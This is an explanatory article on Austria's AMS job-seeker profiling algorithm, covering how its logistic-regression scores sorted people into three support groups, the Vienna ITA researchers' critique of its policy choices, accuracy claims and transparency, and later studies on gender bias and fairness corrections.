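# Doris Allhutter and the Vienna Institute of Technology Assessment on the Austrian AMS job-seeker algorithm

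## What was the AMS algorithm, and how did it score a job seeker?

The "AMS algorithm" is the popular name for a statistical system that Austria's Public Employment Service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), meant to use to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. Its official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), roughly "labour market chances assistance system". It calculated a probability for each person from records the AMS already held, and sorted people into three groups with high, medium and low chances. The group was meant to influence how much help a person got and what kind. The AMS tested the system from late 2018 but never made its use compulsory. The Data Protection Authority banned it in August 2020. A court annulled the ban in September 2025, but the AMS had long since deleted the system.

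The AMS carries out the federal government's labour market policy, and more than a million people register with it in a year. Its counsellors interview job seekers, send them vacancies and decide who gets a training course, a wage subsidy or a place in a subsidised job. Job seekers have a legal claim to unemployment benefit but not to these extras, according to the AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment.

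Choosing got harder in the 2010s. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, shows that the unemployment rate rose from 6.7% in 2011 to 9.1% in 2015 and 2016. From 2009 to 2017, the long-term jobless grew from 14% of the unemployed to 35%, and their share barely fell in the good years that followed. Marte-Huainigg acknowledges a "certain helplessness" inside the service and that money for courses and subsidies was achieving less than it used to.

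Doris Allhutter and Astrid Mager of the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, in Vienna, studied the system with Florian Cech, Fabian Fischer and Gabriel Grill. The team of five also included researchers from TU Wien and the University of Michigan. They wanted to know which social values and policy goals had shaped a tool that its owners presented as objective. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) traces the project back to a 2017 report by the Court of Auditors, when the AMS had more job seekers, a stagnating budget and too few staff. By early 2019 the social ministry expected the system to save staff and money. The team also published a fuller analysis in German, *Der AMS-Algorithmus* (2020).

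### From tender to test phase

The AMS hired Synthesis Forschung, a private research firm in Vienna, to build the model after a Europe-wide tender. The AMS (2019) disclosed to the digital-rights group epicenter.works that the contract was worth €237,142.80 plus VAT. Preparing the data, integrating the model into the AMS's computer system and running pilots cost about another €360,000 a year from 2015. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), dates the concept to 2016.

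The public heard of the plan in October 2018. That month Synthesis published a short description of its method, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter 2018), and the test phase began in November. The computer scored people during the test, but in April 2019 the AMS assured the Ombud that it had not yet treated anyone differently because of a score. Nationwide use was due in 2020, and in March of that year Marte-Huainigg was still preparing staff for a start on 1 July. The date for compulsory use then became 1 January 2021, the day the ban took effect. PPC Land, a marketing trade news site, reports in its account of the 2025 ruling that compulsory use never began. Most of what is known about the consequences of a score therefore comes from plans and guidelines.

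### How the model turned a record into a score

To build the model, Synthesis took past "cases" (single spells of registration with the AMS) and checked how much each person had worked afterwards. There are about 1.2 million cases a year, and the 2018 version used those from 2015 and 2016. The model assigned each new job seeker the probability it had estimated for past job seekers with the same combination of characteristics.

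The AMS calculated a job seeker's probability of finding work using two definitions. The short-term target was at least 90 days of work within 7 months, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within 24 months. Only unsubsidised jobs with full social insurance counted, though they could be part-time.

Holl and colleagues list these inputs:

- sex
- age: under 30, 30 to 49, or 50 and over
- citizenship: Austria, another EU country, or elsewhere
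- education: compulsory school at most; an apprenticeship or vocational middle school; or a higher school-leaving certificate (the Matura) and anything above it
- health impairment: yes or no
- care obligations: yes or no, for women only
- occupation: production or services
- career over the previous four years: whether the person had worked at least 75% of the time, in how many of those years an AMS case had begun, whether any case had lasted 180 days or more, and the most intensive AMS measure the person had taken part in
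- regional labour market: one of five types, based on how many people became unemployed for each person who started a job

The categories were so coarse that a surgeon and a school-leaver with a Matura were in the same one for education. The algorithm did not consider motivation, addiction, debts or housing, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted, and counsellors were responsible for taking these into account.

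The algorithm was designed to count care obligations only for women. Holl and colleagues give 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, but multiplying their categories gives 108,000. The lower figure is right only if men have no care category. The AMS defended the restriction by saying that, in its regressions, care obligations affected the job prospects of unemployed women but not those of men. The restriction became one of the most disputed features of the system.

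To get from the boxes to a probability, Synthesis used logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating yes-or-no outcomes. Each category has a coefficient, a positive or negative number that the software fits to past cases. The model starts from a constant and adds the coefficients of every category that applies to the person. The result, call it *z*, can be any number, so a formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

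IC = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

IC stands for "integration chance". A sum of zero gives an IC of 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards both ends, so the same coefficient changes a middling score more than a very high or very low one.

The AMS used two cut-offs to sort job seekers into three groups. Anyone with a short-term score above 66% went into group A (high chances), anyone with a long-term score below 25% went into group C (low chances), and everyone else went into group B. The AMS told epicenter.works that it set the cut-offs well away from the middle so that doubtful cases would fall into group B. In its checks, the forecasts were right more than 75% of the time in the top and bottom thirds of the range and less often towards 50%.

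Holl and colleagues published the coefficients for one version of the model, the short-term score at the start of a case. Their reference person is a healthy Austrian man under 30 with compulsory schooling at most, a service occupation and a home in the most favourable type of region. In the past four years, he has worked at least three quarters of the time and had no AMS case. All his coefficients are zero, so only the constant of 0.10 counts, which gives a score of 52%. The table below applies the same coefficients to a 35-year-old Austrian woman with an apprenticeship, a service job, the same type of region, a steady work record and one short earlier case without any AMS course.

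| Step | Coefficient | Running sum *z* | IC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Female | −0.14 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 46% |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Earlier case in one of four years | +0.65 | 0.76 | 68% |

A score of 68% puts her in group A. If she has a child to look after, the model subtracts another 0.15, which lowers her score to 65% and puts her in group B. If she also lives in a type 4 region, the least favourable type in this model, it subtracts a further 0.83 and her score falls to 45%. Living in that type of region has about six times as much weight in the model as her sex.

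The largest number in the equation, +1.98, surprisingly goes to people with AMS cases in three or four of the past four years. It would raise the reference man from 52% to 89%. Holl and colleagues do not explain it. The most likely reason is seasonal work, in which people in tourism or construction register every off-season and return to a job a few months later. The coefficients reflect correlations in the data, so this one does not show that registering as unemployed helps anyone find a job.

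The deduction for women can move a woman into a group meant to get more support or into one that gets less. A man with a short-term score of 67% is just inside group A. A woman whose record is otherwise the same has a sum lower by 0.14 and a score of about 64%, which puts her in group B, where the AMS meant to spend more. A man with a long-term score of 27% is just inside group B. For a woman with the same record, the deduction lowers the score to about 24%, which puts her in group C, with less access to costly training.

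The second half of that comparison is a simplification, since −0.14 comes from the short-term model and the long-term model had its own coefficients, which are not public. When epicenter.works asked for them, the AMS replied that documenting the other models would cost around €4,500. The −0.14 might have the wrong sign for some women, because the AMS told the Ombud that in cases of long unemployment the model added to women's scores.

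### Ninety-six models

The published equation was one of 96 that Synthesis estimated to cover every combination of two targets, four populations and 12 points in time. Each person had two models, one for each target. The main population was people whose insurance records had no gaps in the previous four years. Young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers had too little history for the main model, so each of these groups got its own models. Because a person's chances change the longer they are out of work, there were separate models for the start of the case, every third month up to month 24, and months 30, 36 and 48.

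The longer people stayed registered, the more likely they were to be in group C. Among people with complete records, Holl and colleagues put 4% in group C at the start of a case and 32% in group A. Of those still registered after 12 months, 45% were in group C, and after 24 months, 65% were. The AMS recalculated scores every month, so a person could move from one group to another just because time had passed.

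One of Marte-Huainigg's slides describes a real case, a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg with higher education who had been registered for between nine and twelve months. His region was of the most favourable type, but he had worked less than 75% of the previous four years and had been through one long spell of unemployment. The model gave him a short-term score of 25% and a long-term score of 36%. He was in group B because his short-term score was too low for group A and his long-term score was too high for group C.

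Three AMS rules overrode the scores. Everyone under 18 went into group B, because the law requires them to stay in education or training. People aged 18 to 24 could not fall into group C, because Austria guarantees them training. Anyone with a firm promise of a job went into group A. Outside these rules, the counsellor made the final decision. The screen showed both percentages, the suggested group and a few characteristics that stood out, and the counsellor could enter a different group and give a reason. Moving someone down into group C first required an extra round of tests and interviews. The AMS added this step after comparing pilot forecasts with counsellors' own judgements. The two agreed in three cases out of four, and the counsellors tended to be slightly more pessimistic than the forecasts.

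### What each group was to receive

All three groups were to go on receiving job offers, but with different amounts of attention and money. Group A was to use the service desks and have few appointments. The board wanted to exclude its members from longer courses, arguing that these would keep them unemployed for longer than necessary. Group B was to see counsellors more often and get most of the funding. For group C, the AMS planned a new kind of support at outside centres, at least twice as intensive as its own counselling. People could decline this support and stay with their AMS office.

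Accounts differ on whether group C would have received less support. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* described a plan to cut support measures for both groups A and C, because the AMS had found that expensive programmes did little for the hiring chances of either. The AMS told the Ombud that its principle was to give more intensive support to people with lower chances, but conceded in the same letter that low chances might exclude a person from particular funded offers. In the later court record, as PPC Land reports it, group C keeps access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

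These accounts are more compatible than the public dispute suggests. People in group C were to get more conversation and less of the costliest training. The 90–95% is a share of the measures on offer, not of the budget. The missing 5–10% could have taken a much larger share of the budget, since a few long skilled-worker courses can cost more than many short ones.

Disabled people with a recognised status and people over 50 were to receive funding whatever their score, and the special programmes for women were to continue. But Marte-Huainigg's slides also set out how the AMS would judge results in 2020. The target for effective training counted only group B, and the scorecard left out group C when it measured the success of funded programmes. An office's results with people in group C would therefore not affect either measure.

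## What did the ITA researchers find?

The ITA researchers concluded that the AMS algorithm turned choices about welfare policy into numbers that looked neutral, and that it attributed unemployment to the unemployed person. They also found that the AMS's quality figures left out many possible errors, and that counsellors were supposed to correct the scores with little time or information. The two main works behind these findings date from 2020 but had different funders and material.

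### An article and a commissioned report

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* appeared in the journal Frontiers in Big Data in February 2020. Its five authors contributed equally and listed themselves alphabetically, so Allhutter's name coming first does not make her the lead author. The Austrian Science Fund paid for the work through two larger projects, one run by Allhutter and one by Mager.

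The team collected press articles, slides, studies and official papers, and chose eight documents from December 2017 to August 2019 to read closely. These were the Court of Auditors' report, two papers by Synthesis, the social minister's answers to questions in parliament, the ministry's labour market targets, a report by the Ombudsman Board (which monitors public administration), and the AMS's replies to the Ombud for Equal Treatment and to epicenter.works. The researchers did not interview counsellors or job seekers, because the AMS had not yet decided how to use the system. They also did not have the data behind the model. They examined what each document was meant to achieve and did not assess whether its statements were true.

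The 120-page German report came from a separate project, led by Allhutter and Mager, that ran from August 2019 to October 2020. Vitt (2020), in *Socio-Technical Analysis of the so-called AMS-Algorithm*, names the client as the Upper Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees in that province. According to the project's web page, ITA's *An algorithm for the unemployed*, the team now had internal AMS documents as well as public ones, and drew on studies of similar systems abroad. The report could therefore cover how a score was used in the counselling session, including what appeared on the screen, what a counsellor could change and what happened next, although it was still a study of documents and plans.

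### Policy choices behind the score

The article uses the idea of "coproduction" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, to describe how knowledge and government shape each other. Officials collect the facts they can act on, and those facts then make certain actions look natural. The article applies this idea to the "activation" policies that Austria adopted in the 1990s, which aim to change job seekers' behaviour and skills more than to address the shortage of jobs.

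The researchers start with the goals stated in the documents. The Court of Auditors listed the algorithm among projects to increase efficiency. Just over a year later, the ministry wanted good counselling "even with reduced consumption of resources". The researchers see this as a shift from coping with a fixed budget to making further cuts possible.

The researchers note that the AMS chose the periods of 7 and 24 months that define success, and that neither it nor Synthesis explained why. The Ombudsman Board also criticised this lack of explanation. Different periods would have put different people in group C. The choice to spend most on group B was also a policy decision, since a low score can justify either more or less spending on a person. According to the article, Australia, Ireland and Sweden use similar statistics to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and give them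 extra help early.

The claim about individual blame rests on the choice of variables. Almost all of them describe the job seeker, and the only one about the labour market depends on the person's home address. The law also allowed the AMS to collect data on employers, including how they recruit, but the model used none of it. Yet employers' hiring decisions largely determine the coefficients. If firms avoid applicants over 50, the model lowers an applicant's score for being over 50. Job seekers can do very little about their scores, since they cannot change their age or work history. The researchers found one partial exception, taking part in AMS courses, which requires the AMS's support.

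This part of the argument is convincing about what a counsellor and client would see, but it relies on the number of variables and ignores their weights. In the one set of coefficients that Synthesis published, region could lower a score far more than sex and slightly more than age. The model did reflect the state of the local labour market, though it expressed the result as a property of the person.

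The authors also object to how the ministry described group C. The ministry wanted to "stabilise" these people's personal situation and strengthen their motivation, which implies that they are unstable and unmotivated. The model could put someone in this group on the first day of unemployment, before they had applied for any jobs.

The AMS, by contrast, told the Ombud that intensive counselling often did more for people on the margins of the labour market than training or subsidised jobs. It did not expect to spend less on disadvantaged target groups once the outside centres were included. It also cited an encouraging evaluation of a pilot of the new support. In a leaflet about the system, the Sozialministerium (social ministry) promised better individual support and a "voluntary offer" in place of "pointless courses".

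Document analysis shows that the ministry hoped for savings and that the designers made choices they did not explain, but it cannot show that the AMS would have spent less on group C or that clients in that group would have done worse. The article's subtitle, *How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*, presents as fact something the authors could only predict. They concede in their conclusion that it was not yet clear whether people with interrupted work histories would get fewer resources.

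### What the hit rate left out

The AMS defended the model by pointing to its hit rate. The figures in the first Synthesis paper measure precision, the share of people placed in a group who turn out to belong there. Precision was 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C, depending on the model and the population. Synthesis gave no figure for group B.

The article uses an example to show why one can learn little about a model from precision alone. Suppose 30 out of 100 job seekers belong in group A. One model places 30 people in A and gets 24 right. A more cautious model places only 10 there and gets 8 right.

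| | Model places 30 in A | Model places 10 in A |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly placed in A | 24 | 8 |
| Wrongly placed in A | 6 | 2 |
| Belong in A but left out | 6 | 22 |
| Rightly left out | 64 | 68 |
| Precision for group A | 80% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 76% |

Both models have a precision of 80%, but the one that selects fewer people makes twice as many errors and misses 22 of the 30 people it should find. A developer can therefore keep a group's precision high by making the group smaller.

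The AMS had done some tuning of this kind. Synthesis wrote that it had set the cut-offs by a statistical rule that balances correct forecasts of success against correct forecasts of failure. The AMS told the Ombud that it had set them to reach the hit rates it reported. So those rates were partly a design target, and the researchers are right that the rates do not independently prove the model's quality.

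When the Ombud asked how the errors divided into false positives and false negatives, the AMS replied that the distinction made no sense for its model. The model predicts success for people in group A, so it can only be wrong about those who fail to find enough work. It predicts failure for people in group C, so it can only be wrong about those who succeed. It makes no prediction for everyone else, who is placed in group B, so in the AMS's view nobody there can be misclassified. This is consistent with the AMS's definitions, but a person in group B who finds a lasting job within weeks has still received a more expensive service than necessary, which the AMS does not count as an error.

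The published figures cover the mistakes most likely to harm job seekers. A precision of 81–91% for group C means that 9 to 19 of every 100 people placed there found enough work, and these people could have lost access to costly training as a result of their placement. In group A, 16 to 20 of every 100 did not find the work that the model predicted, and they would have had few appointments. The errors in group B, which were not counted, mostly concern money spent on people who, by the AMS's own reasoning, did not need it or would not benefit. The missing group B figures therefore weaken the claim of efficiency more than they hide harm to individuals.

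Precision could also vary between groups of people. Synthesis published figures for only nine combinations of population and time, and none for recent migrants at the start of a case. In *Algorithmic Welfare*, a lecture on the German report, Allhutter (2021) gives a range of 69–94% for other segments, with many values between 80% and 85%. She estimates that about 120,000 people had wrong results.

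According to Marte-Huainigg's training slides, about 30,500 combinations of characteristics occurred in the data, but only about 7,700 of them had more than ten cases. Logistic regression can still score a rare combination because it adds up coefficients estimated from everyone, but with ten or fewer past cases, there is little to check the score against.

The AMS nevertheless promoted the hit rate, telling the German weekly Jungle World that its 85% was the highest of any algorithm used by an employment service in the EU. The newspaper concluded that the system miscategorised 15% of cases, but the AMS's 85% applied only to forecasts of low chances. The comparison with other countries is also doubtful. An OECD survey of profiling systems listed an "accuracy" for Austria, but *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* notes that this number may be precision.

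The Ombudsman Board raised a different problem, which the article also discusses. If forecasts of low chances keep coming true, the AMS's help has not improved those people's prospects. If the AMS found a way to help group C into regular jobs, more of its forecasts would be wrong and the measured precision would drop. The researchers worry that an agency that wants to keep its precision high might put less effort into helping group C find work. They offer no evidence that anyone at the AMS reasoned this way.

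### The counsellor as a safety net

The AMS described the score as both an objective estimate and a "second opinion" that counsellors should question. The researchers thought these descriptions gave counsellors conflicting guidance. Counsellors were supposed to compare the score with the client's biography, allow for motivation and other things missing from the data, discuss the result with the client, and give reasons for any change. They also remained responsible for the decision. This role mattered for the system's legal status because the law treats fully automated decisions more strictly.

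The AMS wanted the system to make counselling more efficient. According to ITA's summary, the German report concluded that counselling would get faster only if counsellors routinely accepted the computer's classification. In *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit*, Allhutter and Mager (2021) expected counsellors to do so, because sessions were already short and the system added new tasks. Even Synthesis warned against letting the score become the "first opinion".

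The conclusion is plausible but a little too simple, because the AMS also hoped to save effort by giving group A fewer appointments. It could have done that even if counsellors checked every score carefully. Nobody measured how long a careful check took or how often counsellors made one.

Counsellors also had little to check the score against. The AMS had promised the Ombud that clients would hear which factors had most influenced their classification. According to Marte-Huainigg, the screen showed explanatory texts only for people with complete records, so about 30% of clients had none. The texts named characteristics that stood out, but she warns in her slides that these were not the cause of the classification, so a counsellor who read them out as reasons would have misled the client.

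Allhutter uses a scenario to illustrate how correcting a job seeker's classification could go wrong, though it doesn't show how often this would happen. Schifteh A., a well-educated woman from outside the EU, has a score of 22%, which puts her in group C. Her Austrian record is incomplete, so the screen doesn't explain the score. Her counsellor thinks her job prospects are very good, but the system suggests moving her up only to group B, where several courses become available. Schifteh A. had planned to apply for jobs immediately, but she now doubts herself, accepts a course and starts applying later.

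The AMS answered that its counsellors had a solid grounding in statistics and knew that forecasts could be wrong. It planned workshops, an interactive training tool and written criteria for overruling the score. But according to the article, knowing the average error rate does not help a counsellor recognise which forecast is wrong. The training could still have helped in cases like Schifteh A.'s, where the counsellor knows something that is missing from the data.

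The AMS's performance targets gave counsellors another reason not to change a score. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, the 2020 targets considered only the computed group. If a counsellor moved someone from C to B and a course then led to a job, the success would not have counted towards the target for effective training.

The article's evidence of how counsellors behave in practice comes from Poland, where Niklas and colleagues (2015) studied a similar profiling system. They found that counsellors hardly ever changed the profile the system suggested, and grew suspicious of job seekers who asked how the system had worked it out. This is the article's best evidence for the danger of "rubber-stamping", because it comes from a system in daily use.

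The Polish evidence does not apply directly to Austria, where counsellors were to have written guidelines for overruling the score. Poland was also harsher on those who objected. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that people who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and, with it, their access to public healthcare. In the AMS's own pilot, counsellors disagreed with one forecast in four. If they had changed far fewer than that in their daily work, it would have suggested that they were deferring to the computer.

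### What outsiders could check

The researchers were more critical of the AMS's transparency than the Ombudsman Board, which praised the AMS for trying to be transparent. The first Synthesis paper explained the logistic formula in detail but gave the coefficients for only one of the 96 models. It did not properly define "health impairment" or "care obligations", or explain why recent migrants needed a separate model. The AMS described its data sources more fully only after other bodies had sent it formal questions.

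Some of the missing definitions existed inside the AMS. Marte-Huainigg's slides show that the health variable came from a single yes-or-no field in the client's record. A woman could count as having care obligations for 15 years after a birth notice or a claim for childcare benefit, regardless of her actual arrangements at home. Publishing these two rules would have taken little effort and helped outsiders see how rough the variables were.

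The article's further finding, that job seekers had no formal process for demanding an explanation of their classification, goes too far. In one of the eight documents, the AMS wrote that clients could already ask about their group and that a data protection request would in future produce the reasons for it. In a dispute, clients could go to a manager or to an AMS ombudsperson, who would at least make sure that a second person looked at the case. But they had no right to have the classification corrected, and if client and counsellor still disagreed, the counsellor decided, because nobody had a legal claim to a particular course or form of support.

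Even a willing counsellor could not have explained much, because the coefficients do not show why people with a particular characteristic found less work in the past. In *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, the AMS asked staff to answer questions honestly and respectfully, but to centre the conversation on the client's opportunities rather than on the group or the percentages. This is sensible advice for a counselling session, but it would not have made the score easier to contest.

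### What the researchers recommended

The recommendations became more demanding as the project went on. In a July 2019 news item, *When algorithms divide people*, ITA asked whether AMS staff had the training and encouragement to correct the score. In a two-page policy brief, *AMS Algorithm on trial* (2020), Allhutter, Fischer and Mager called for training in the use of algorithms, full transparency about their effects and public participation.

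The German report also recommended that public bodies in general take measures against discrimination and disclose enough about their systems and data for outsiders to evaluate them on technical, legal and democratic grounds. It called for public consultation, training for counsellors and job seekers, and rights for those affected to see their data and object. The right to object would have made the most difference to job seekers, because the AMS's complaint procedure gave the counsellor the final say.

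The AMS had not commissioned a technology assessment before the test phase. It told the Ombud that it did not regard the system as a major change to its practice. It did carry out a data protection impact assessment, although it believed the law did not require one. By March 2020 it was also preparing research to accompany the launch. That research could have tested the team's predictions about counsellors, but the AMS never launched the system.

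In 2021 Allhutter and Mager planned to exchange findings with researchers from Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and Poland, as error-prone systems were spreading through European welfare administration.

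## Did the system discriminate?

The AMS algorithm lowered some people's scores because of their sex, age, health or citizenship, and the AMS published figures that showed it. Whether this was discrimination depends largely on whom the model's mistakes harmed and how a low score affected the help a person received. The first study to measure the mistakes appeared in 2025 and covers people under 25 in Vienna. Among those who did not find work, the model had wrongly given many more women than men a high chance of finding it. Nobody has measured how low scores affected the help people received, because the system never went into compulsory use.

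### Who objected, and to what

The dispute began in October 2018 over the −0.14 for being female in the equation that Synthesis published. Grosch and Hawlik (2020), in *Das Arbeitsmarkt-Chancen-Modell im medialen und parlamentarischen Diskurs*, followed the debate in parliament and three newspapers until March 2020. The debate centred on women, people with health impairments and the long-term unemployed. Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, replied in the newspaper Der Standard that the charge of discriminating against women was painful and nonsensical. He wrote that the system took account of the discrimination women still faced on the labour market, and that the counsellor would make the final decision.

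The Social Democrats, then in opposition, were at least as worried about group C. Heinisch-Hosek (2018) put a question to the social minister, Beate Hartinger-Klein of the Freedom Party, in *„Personalisierte Arbeitsmarktbetreuung“ durch das AMS und Algorithmus zur Segmentierung*. Budgets for employment programmes were falling and the AMS was short of staff. Heinisch-Hosek and her colleagues warned that concentrating on the middle group would in effect exclude people with low chances from help in finding work (Austrian Parliament, 2018). They also asked how the minister would prevent further exclusion of women and disabled people. According to Grosch and Hawlik, the minister's reply covered women but not disabled people.

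The city of Vienna complained in an open letter that the AMS was already sorting people without telling counsellors what to do with the result. Kontrast.at, a news site run by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, reports that the city counted 61,000 of its 140,000 registered job seekers in group C. The site also reports that employee representatives on the AMS's administrative board did not vote for the system, while a board member from the Economic Chamber stressed the efficient use of funds.

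Herbert Pichler of the Austrian Disability Council feared that the model would automatically put disabled people in group C and that they would lose places in social enterprises, which offer subsidised jobs. He was wrong that this would be automatic, because health was only one of many inputs, but his worry about the jobs was better founded. In its letter to the Ombud for Equal Treatment, the AMS asked whether it should still offer such a job to someone when both the counsellor's assessment and the computer's prediction were that the person would find no lasting work afterwards. Günther Kräuter of the Ombudsman Board wanted to let the job seeker choose. The AMS answered that the law did not allow this, because people had to take a job that would help them back into work, and the AMS could not pay for one that would not.

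Kräuter also objected that single mothers lost further points for their circumstances, and he doubted that counsellors would often correct a computer. The Ombud sent the AMS 20 questions in March 2019, including one about the deductions for all women and everyone over 30. In *AMS Algorithmus*, Czák (2019) filed a formal request for information that June on behalf of epicenter.works. The AMS noted in its reply that the group wanted the source code. Abroad, AlgorithmWatch had already made the charge of discrimination in its headline, *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*.

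### Unequal scores

The ITA researchers' basic objection is that Synthesis fitted the model to a labour market that already disadvantaged some groups, so employers' past refusals lower the scores of later applicants. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* points out that some of this can happen indirectly, since the region variable may stand in for ethnicity where a minority is concentrated in one district. The AMS replied that the scores described a "harsh reality" it had not created.

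The two sides agree about the data. When the Ombud asked why the model compared everyone with a young Austrian man, the AMS correctly answered that the choice of reference person doesn't affect anyone's score. If Synthesis had chosen a woman, the same equation would have shown a bonus for men instead of a penalty for women.

The "reality" in the data, however, includes the AMS's own past decisions. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues note in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025) that many of the past job seekers had received help from the AMS. The score therefore estimates a person's chance of finding work if counsellors keep giving help as before, whereas an agency would want to know the chance without help before withholding a course.

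In the coefficients for young adults, which Achterhold and colleagues reprint, having taken part in an AMS measure lowers the score by 0.13 to 0.48, depending on the type of measure. This is probably because counsellors send people with poor prospects on courses, so it does not show that courses do harm. But it weakens the ITA team's suggestion that job seekers could influence their scores by taking part in measures, since in this version of the model taking part could only lower them.

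The researchers also criticised the separate model for people with a "migration background". These people had too little history for the main model, but that does not explain why they needed a different model from other people with gaps in their records. The AMS did not offer the plausible explanation that a gap means something different for someone who has just arrived in Austria than for someone who has been out of work there.

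The AMS's other defence was weaker. It told the Ombud that the model used only three broad classes of citizenship, from which one could not infer ethnic origin even indirectly. But people from outside the EU are more likely than Austrian citizens to belong to an ethnic minority in Austria. The researchers make the same point about "migration background".

The mathematician Paola Lopez analysed the same model in *Reinforcing Intersectional Inequality via the AMS Algorithm in Austria* (2019). Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages can combine into something different from their sum. For example, a woman of Turkish descent may face a kind of discrimination that neither men of Turkish descent nor other women face. The ITA researchers take up this argument with the example of a 51-year-old woman with a migration background, for whom the model simply adds up one deduction for each characteristic.

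This objection is sound for a single equation like the published one, but the whole system was less rigid. It counted care obligations only for women, which lets two characteristics interact. Its separate models also allowed the effect of sex to vary. Being female subtracts 0.14 in the main model and adds 0.20 in the model for young adults. The separate model for recent migrants, which the researchers criticise, could therefore also have captured what is particular to migrant women. It would not have done so for a Turkish woman with decades of Austrian records, because her score came from the main model.

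There is also some doubt about how the AMS computed the scores. Christine Aschbacher, a later labour minister, told parliament that the system awarded no points and instead sorted people into more than 35,000 clusters. Achterhold and colleagues say the published regression simplifies a procedure that the AMS has not fully disclosed. If the AMS took each cluster's success rate directly from past cases, the scores would reflect combined disadvantages without adding up a separate effect for each one. This would work only for clusters with enough past cases, and most had ten or fewer.

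### Unequal errors

A group's scores can be lower than other people's but correct on average, or they can be wrong more often. The AMS pointed out in its defence that counsellors in the pilot had been slightly more pessimistic about people's chances than the software. The ITA researchers thought the counsellors might just have been more cautious. It is unclear from the pilot which judgement was fairer, because the AMS did not report whether the counsellors or the software turned out to be right, or whether the difference varied by sex or origin.

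Achterhold and colleagues were the first to check the model against what happened to real job seekers. They used a survey of 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who registered with the AMS in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official employment records. They kept the 678 who were under 25, applied the published coefficients for young adults, and compared the results with who had met the AMS's short-term target. The model could only place these people in group A or B, because group C excluded anyone under 25. Those wrongly placed in A would miss out on support, while those wrongly placed in B would get support they didn't need.

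The model did badly. On the 30% of people set aside for testing, it was right 67% of the time. Only half of those it placed in group A found enough work, although the AMS's documentation put this share at 73% for this version. It also placed in group B 85% of the people who did find enough work. These rates imply that about a third of the test group found enough work, so placing everyone in group B would have been right just as often.

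The researchers compared the shares of men and women placed in group A, both among everyone ("statistical parity") and among people with the same outcome, such as those who did not find enough work ("equal opportunity"). In the test group, about 39% of women and 30% of men found work. The model placed about 21% of women and less than 2% of men in group A, so it widened a real gap of 9 percentage points to 19. Among people who did not find work, the rate of wrong placements in A was also 19 points higher for women. That rate was only 7% overall, so nearly all of these errors must have affected women.

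This is the opposite of what the public had feared in 2018. The bonus of 0.20 raises a young woman's score by four or five percentage points near the cut-off, which is enough to put some women above it, where they can't get support. Motherhood lowers the score by much more. Care obligations subtract 1.05 in this model, so a young woman with a score of 66% would drop to about 40% if she had a child.

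The authors then tried to reduce the gap. The table shows the AMS model, a regression they fitted to their own data, and several corrected versions. Gaps are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision for group A | Gap in placements in A | Gap in wrong placements in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS model | 67% | 50% | 19 | 19 |
| AMS model, separate cut-offs for men and women | 64% | 38% | 2 | 4 |
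| New regression | 69% | 55% | 30 | 23 |
| New regression, cases reweighted | 66% | 48% | 10 | 9 |
| New regression with a fairness constraint | 66% | 49% | 12 | 0 |

Fitting a new regression to the survey data without any correction widened the gap. Reweighting narrowed it by giving more weight to women who had stayed jobless and men who had found work. The fairness constraint limited how strongly the results could correlate with a person's sex. Separate cut-offs came closest to equal treatment overall, but applied different rules to men and women.

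Achterhold and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy tolerable. This seems generous for the separate cut-offs. With them, 11% of the people who did not find work were wrongly placed in A, up from 7%. More people would have gone without support they needed, though they would have been more evenly split between men and women. Putting everyone in group B would have eliminated the gap without reducing accuracy, but it would also have defeated the purpose of sorting people.

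The evidence is also thin. The test group had about 200 people, and the published rates imply that the model placed only about 20 of them in group A, so a few different cases could have changed the gaps considerably. The researchers had to use survey answers as a proxy for health, and having children as a proxy for care obligations. Some participants may have found work because a counsellor had helped them.

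The findings do not apply to older job seekers. For them, the main model included a deduction for women at the start of a case, so the errors might be in the opposite direction. They could also be placed in group C, where a wrong placement could deny them expensive training. The model could also perform better for them because it used a longer work history.

The study did not test citizenship, and its list of coefficients for young adults does not include one for citizenship. The closest evidence comes from Belgium. According to Achterhold and colleagues, Desiere and Struyven (2021) found that the Flemish employment service's model wrongly predicted long-term unemployment more often for people of non-Belgian origin, disabled people and older people. The model was more accurate than a simple set of rules but also more unequal. The AMS model might have had the same problem, but nobody outside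 the AMS had the data to check.

### Unequal support

Kopf denied discrimination and also wrote that women would "profit" from the algorithm. He argued that women were overrepresented in group B, which was to get most of the funding. The AMS had told the Ombud the same, adding that women were underrepresented in the other two groups, especially A. This supports Kopf's claim for women as a whole, but not for a woman whom the deduction moved from B to C. Grosch and Hawlik object that the distribution could change at any time, because nothing guaranteed women a share of group B.

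The AMS said that older people and refugees were overrepresented in group C. How much this would have disadvantaged them depended on the kind of help. The board wanted to pay higher wage subsidies for people with lower chances, but to offer intensive skilled-worker training and subsidised employment projects only where a counsellor or outside centre expected them to succeed. The AMS conceded that people could suffer indirect unequal treatment in this area. It argued that special programmes and reserved budgets kept the risk small, and that the law would permit what remained.

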